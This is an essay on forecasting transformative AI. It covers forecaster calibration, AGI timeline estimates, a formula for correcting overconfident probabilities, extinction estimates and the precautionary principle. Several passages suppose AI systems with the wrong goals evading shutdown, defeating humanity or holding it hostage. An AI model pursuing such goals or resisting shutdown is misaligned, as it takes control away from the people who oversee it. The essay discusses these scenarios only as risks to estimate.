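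In February 2026 the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Institute's summary misrepresents the full report. By July several systems had probably drawn level, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a difference well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This progress is at most a mild surprise, because the panel's forecast was for beating the superforecasters' score, not matching it, and half of all events should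 happen before their median forecast dates if the forecasts are well calibrated.

Metaculus found little sign of overconfidence in its yes-or-no questions about AI. On 64 of them, the community's average Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the community's forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, they would still have scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. The site's algorithm, which extremizes the forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182. This is some evidence that the community was too cautious on these questions, although the weighting may account for part of the improvement.

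### Finding overconfidence before the answers are known

Some forecasts show overconfidence before their deadline. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, points out that no possible answer falls inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half of the readers can be right, though each claimed to be 90% sure. He found similar overconfidence on the other questions.

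The same reasoning works for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose 50 people give transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by some date, and another 50 give it 99%. Half of them will be wrong, though each put the chance of that at only 1%. Carlini criticizes both people who are sure that AGI is coming and people who are sure that language models will never be useful. But disagreement can't show which group should change its forecast, and comparing forecasts can't reveal overconfidence if all 100 people say 1% and all are wrong.

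Revisions are another early sign. If forecasters can tell which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. A single upward revision could be a response to news, but a long series of them would suggest that the panel keeps underrating AI. The AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later during 2025 and, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), slightly earlier by August 2026.

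### Short-run accuracy, long-run beliefs and the questions for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved XPT questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The AI Digest survey gave a similar result over a shorter period. People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

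The XPT result may partly reflect how poorly 38 questions measure skill. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in participants' accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero with 169 participants. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. So the Olympiad miss is a reason to question the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it doesn't establish that their estimates of long-run risk are too low.

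More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought this more likely. The answer also depends on Bostrom's standards for AGI and his willingness to announce it, so very capable AI could exist even if the answer is "no".

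Other questions for 2030 relate more closely to economic change, covering the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI". The 2030 questions also cover the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air. The Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risks.

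## Applying the adjustments to transformative AI

Published forecasts of transformative AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because forecasters use different definitions. Most forecasters now make forecasts about AGI instead of economic growth.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance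 by the end of 2035 is below 20%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Metaculus users expect AGI sooner. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), in early 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which implies more than 50% by the end of 2035. But the site's main AGI question defines AGI by a short list of tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions and convincing judges that the system is human. A system might pass all of these tests without being able to replace most accountants.

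The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds a similar gap. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken a year before, so the experts' view isn't very stable either.

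The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he was more alarmed, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, seems to be coming in 2027 after all.

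Much of that alarm followed a report of 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks some people are overreacting to the report. He gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

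A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss risks from AI, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000". The writer argues that most AI experts do not share the forum's expectations, that AGI will require fundamental research as well as larger models, and that forecasts of early AGI depend on the forecasters' guesses.

### Estimates of extinction and catastrophe

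The table combines figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as Hadshar reports them, with more recent ones from Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | The same | 3% |
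| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | The same | 12% |
| AI Futures Project team, 2026 | AI with the wrong goals causes literal extinction | 10% to 30% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% |
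| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. This forecast is conditional on somebody building it, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.38%.

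Some of the mid-range estimates may already allow for error. Axios notes that people inside an AI laboratory may say 10% to mean that they are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says 10% for that reason is stating a fallback probability, which needs no further correction.

### A procedure for correcting a forecast

The argument-failure formula described earlier needs only a few inputs, so one person can apply it to their own forecast in an afternoon. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere suggests much the same steps to his forecasting group, which are to ask what probability a model gives, whether the model is roughly correct, and what the probability would be if it isn't. A fuller version has six steps.

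1. Write down the event, the deadline and any conditions.
2. Write down the stated probability, p, and the argument for it.
3. Estimate the chance, w, that the argument is seriously flawed.
4. Choose a fallback probability, b, without using that argument.
5. Calculate the adjusted probability, q = (1 − w)p + wb.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable values of w and b, and report the range.

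The first step can change a forecast more than the rest. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Under that condition, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gives an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that delayed it past that date, the unconditional figure would be 60%. People also compare forecasts whose definitions only roughly match. FutureSearch tracks how several researchers' AGI dates have changed, but acknowledges that its single definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely.

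For the third step, Sempere asks whether the concepts in the argument are solid enough to support a chain of reasoning, and whether its unstated assumptions will hold. He also worries that people hear a skewed selection of arguments. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is one in a million usually works on something else, while those who take it seriously may spend years improving their case. When a newcomer finds that every objection already has a reply, this is therefore weaker evidence for the case than it seems. This is a reason to raise w for the better-developed side of a debate, even when the newcomer can't find a mistake.

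For the fourth step, the examples below use 12%, which Laplace's rule gives for the ten years from 2026. Using the about nine years left until the end of 2035 would give 11%, but the difference hardly matters here.

### A stated probability of 0.01%

Suppose the forum writer's forecast is exactly 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, and refers to AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.2%, which is about 120 times the stated probability.

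Another comment on the forum shows how loosely people choose such numbers. Its writer had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 0.1%, the same as their figure for a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election. The writer then found a published estimate of 0.02% for one independent candidate in 2016 and cut the AGI figure to match, without having changed their mind about AI. The comment also suggested that AGI was less likely than being struck by lightning within nine years, which has a chance of about 1 in 135,000. The correction removes all of these differences, because 0.02% and 1 in 135,000 also become 1.2%.

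The writer would do better to examine the argument. Its appeal to expert opinion supports the view that AGI isn't imminent, but the median expert forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still implies a chance of AGI by 2039 about 2,000 times as large as 0.01%. AGI may need new fundamental research, but a 0.01% forecast also requires that such research will almost certainly not succeed by 2035. Showing that someone else's forecast depends on guesses is a reason to ignore that forecast, which leaves a reader with the fallback rather than 0.01%.

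### A stated probability of 95%

Suppose somebody else is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, because AI is speeding up its own development. With a 30% chance that this argument is flawed and the same fallback of 12%, the adjusted probability is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 70%.

Halstead made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026. The AI Futures Project's model, with his own inputs, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%, partly because of factors nobody had thought to include. The formula gives the same reductions if the model has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed and the fallbacks are 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2035. He didn't calculate them this way, and other combinations would fit. But his adjustment implies fallbacks of roughly that size unless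 he put the chance of a flaw much higher or lower.

His colleague Eli Lifland corrects the date instead of the probability. An earlier version of the model forecast a slightly stronger milestone, a superhuman coder, for December 2028. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. He still adds time to the new model's dates, but less, because the group has tested it more thoroughly.

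Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident when the group's three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive gave about the same date. The methods are based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue, and on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Their agreement is weaker evidence against a flaw than agreement between independent methods would be, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model. A mistaken view of AI progress could therefore affect them all.

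### Which conclusions survive other inputs

The two examples used different chances of a flaw, 10% for the sceptic and 30% for the person who was nearly certain, but nothing in the procedure justifies the difference. One argument for it is that arrival by 2035 requires many things to go right, whereas a single obstacle could prevent it. However, recent evidence suggests that the sceptic should have the higher chance of a flaw. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Swapping the two chances of a flaw gives 3.6% for the sceptic and 87% for the other forecaster.

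The table applies the same inputs to both forecasts. The fallback of 2.6% comes from Davidson's central estimate, with each calendar year as one trial. The 50% figure is close to what Metaculus users believe.

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback | 0.01% becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 94% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.13% | 94% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.51% | 95% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.27% | 86% |
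| 10% | 12% | 1.2% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 91% |
| 30% | 2.6% | 0.79% | 67% |
| 30% | 12% | 3.6% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 82% |

The sceptic can still say that AGI by the end of 2035 is unlikely, since the highest figure in the third column is 15%. But an estimate of 0.01% more than triples in every row and exceeds 0.1% in all but the first. If the fallback probability is 12%, the adjusted probability stays below 0.02% only if the argument has less than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being flawed, and few arguments about technology nine years ahead are that reliable.

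The other forecaster can still say that AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. With a fallback of 12%, the adjusted probability falls below 50% only if the argument has more than a 54% chance of being flawed, and a forecaster who thought a flaw was that likely wouldn't really believe the argument. But the adjusted probability stays at 90% or higher only if the chance of a flaw is below 6%.

The correction for 95% looks gentler than the one for 0.01% only because 95% is much less extreme. A forecast as extreme as 0.01% would be 99.99%. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 12% fallback, 99.99% becomes 91%. The chance of being wrong rises almost 900-fold, compared with a rise of about 120-fold in the sceptic's chance of AGI. The near-certain forecast moves further because the fallback is closer to 0% than to 100%.

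The two forecasters can use different fallbacks. If the sceptic's argument fails, that is some evidence for AGI, and the sceptic may have to take the fast progress of recent years at face value, so a fallback above 12% would make sense. If the other forecaster's argument fails, perhaps because AI turns out not to speed up its own development, the fallback could be lower than 12%.

The two people still disagree strongly after the correction. Their original probabilities of AGI by 2035, 0.01% and 95%, correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about 190,000. With the adjusted probabilities of 1.2% and 70%, the factor is about 190. Allowing for mistakes removes most of the gap in log-odds, but only evidence about AI can settle which adjusted probability is closer to the truth.

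### Catastrophe after superintelligence

The same procedure works less well for the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, because people disagree about the fallback and no base rate could settle the disagreement. Some treat survival as the normal outcome, since humanity has survived every earlier technology. Others think people would normally lose control to anything much more capable than themselves, so survival needs a special explanation.

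The low forecast comes from the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and estimated the chance of catastrophe in five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people will ever build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to give them acceptable goals, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no warning leads people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%, or 2.9% without the first stage, which is dropped here because the question assumes that superintelligence exists. The table compares the 2.9% forecast with one of 95%, using a 30% chance of a flaw for both.

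| Fallback | 2.9% becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 70% |
| 50% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 29% | 94% |

The fallback now has a large effect on the low forecast, which ends anywhere from 2.3% to 29%. But whatever the fallback, the low forecast stays below a third and the high one above two thirds. The remaining gap depends on the chance of a flaw. Sempere, for example, thinks that chance is high. He gives about a 40% probability that AI that could seek power will be developed by 2070, and about a 10% probability of doom. If all of that doom would come from such AI, his probability of doom given its development is about 25%. Getting from 95% to 25% with a fallback of 10% takes an 82% chance that the argument for 95% is flawed. So he is rejecting most of that argument, rather than accepting it with a small allowance for error.

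*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, objects that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit mass murder, or a single hostile system could hold humanity hostage even if all the others were safe. But Bentham's Bulldog had assigned a separate 8% to misuse by people, so his figure for all AI catastrophes is several times his 2.6%.

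The reply also gives an example in which dividing a forecast into steps exaggerates the danger. Someone could reason that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and give each year a 99% chance, which would make the chance of surviving all of them only 37%. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes 99% from 99.9% for the year 2093, yet using 99.9% for every year would raise the chance of surviving the whole period to 90%.

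The tournament provides a partial check on these conditional forecasts. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. In the tournament, they gave a 0.225% chance of extinction caused by AI, without that condition. The experts gave 6% and 2%. The follow-up question was also slightly different because it didn't specify AI as the cause. Still, most superforecasters doubted both that AGI would arrive soon and that it would kill everyone if it did. Faster progress since 2022 is a reason for them to revise the first belief, but by itself it is little evidence about the second.

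### Choosing inputs to get a wanted answer

An obvious weakness of the procedure is that the user picks the inputs. With a fallback of 12%, the sceptic can turn 0.01% into 0.1% by choosing a 0.75% chance of a flaw, or into 5% by choosing 42%. Someone who wants a particular answer can work backwards to inputs that sound reasonable.

A forecaster's existing views can bias the inputs to any forecast built from judgments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland first looked at the results of a simplified version of the model. It is harder to steer a forecast towards a preferred result if the forecaster writes down the inputs before calculating, asks an opponent to choose the fallback, or uses the same fallback for two opposing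 forecasts.

The formula also limits the size of the adjustment, since q always lies between the stated probability and the fallback. More usefully, we can work backwards from someone's final answer to find how reliable they assume the argument is. The sceptic who settles on 0.1% is implicitly claiming that the argument is 99.25% reliable, and other people can then ask why.

### When an argument earns an extreme probability

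If people always gave their argument a 10% chance of being flawed, they could never be nearly certain about AGI, however good the evidence became. They therefore have to lower that estimate as they test the argument, as Lifland did when he reduced his allowance for errors in the newer model.

The fallback can also be very small, as it was for a lottery ticket. Laplace's rule currently gives AGI about a 1.4% chance per year, or roughly 0.03% per week. Even a 30% chance of a flaw would add only about 0.01 percentage points to a forecast for the coming week. A low probability is therefore easy to defend for a very short period, but becomes harder to defend with each year added to the deadline.

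Evidence could also justify a probability close to 100%. If an AI system had already outperformed most professionals in nearly every office job at an affordable price by 2034, a forecast of 99% for the following year might be reasonable, because it would depend little on arguments that could be flawed. Forecasts made in 2026 lack that evidence and depend more on such arguments.

### What a charge of overconfidence leaves unanswered

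*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes a more basic objection. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, not that people ought to have a particular level of confidence in this. A critic who calls the two men overconfident has therefore not shown which step of their argument is wrong. The critic also doesn't know all the experience behind their confidence, which includes many years of looking for a solution without finding one. The piece adds that a reader who finished this one short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would be making a mistake.

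Readers can use this procedure to decide how much to believe an argument given what they know, but it can't show whether the argument is sound. A 30% chance of a flaw reflects the reader's ability to judge the argument. Someone who has seen more of the evidence can reasonably use a smaller chance of a flaw, just as METR's researchers can reasonably rely more on their findings at Anthropic than readers who saw only the censored version.

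But years of failed searching are weak evidence here, as they were for AGI. If people had searched for a way to control superintelligence for 20 years without success, and we knew nothing else, Laplace's rule would give a 32% chance of success in the next ten years. A specific reason why the problem can't be solved in time would be better evidence, and the book's argument has to include one.

### Acting on a small probability

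Deciding what to believe about AI is different from deciding what to do about it. For the second decision, the philosopher Huw Price proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present harms.

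As a very rough comparison, he uses commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year among some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly 1 per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the whole species. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times the limit, and even their 1-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030 is ten times the limit. Both estimates exceed it with or without a correction for overconfidence.

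Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to dismiss the risk from AI, who would need a very strong case. Emergency doctors similarly treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The argument is persuasive when a precaution does little harm, like an extra blood test. It is less persuasive for a long ban on AI development, because a false alarm could then also do serious harm, for example by delaying medical treatments.

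The unequal burden also applies only to action, not to the probability estimate. Someone who raises 0.01% to 1% "to be on the safe side" because the disaster would be so large, and then multiplies that 1% by the number of possible deaths, counts the size of the disaster twice. It is better to estimate the probability first and consider the stakes afterwards. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, a 3% chance means 240 million, and a 1 in a million chance means 8,000. All three might justify some research, but not the same sacrifices.

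Superforecasters in the tournament put extinction from AI below 1%, but Hadshar reports that they gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. When the survey after the tournament asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, they gave more to nuclear war than to AI. One explanation is that they thought AI risk was neglected, in which case the best use of extra money depends on current spending as well as on the probability of extinction.

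Another challenge for Price's rule is Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any policy. In a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give the threat, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

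Price accepts that this is a reasonable concern and answers that decisions have to depend on the expertise of those giving the warning. He also thinks the concern is irrelevant to AI, because leading researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. That reply works for anyone who accepts an estimate of 1% or more, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the researchers are badly wrong and puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Allowing for a flaw in that person's own argument may raise the figure to 1 in 10,000, which is no longer the kind of probability that the mugger relies on. However, someone who uses a fallback probability of 1% for every frightening story will have to pay the mugger.

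For many decisions, being prepared for both outcomes matters more than whether the probability is 1.2% or 70%. Zvi argues that a good plan has to work both if the crucial events happen in 2027 and if they take longer.
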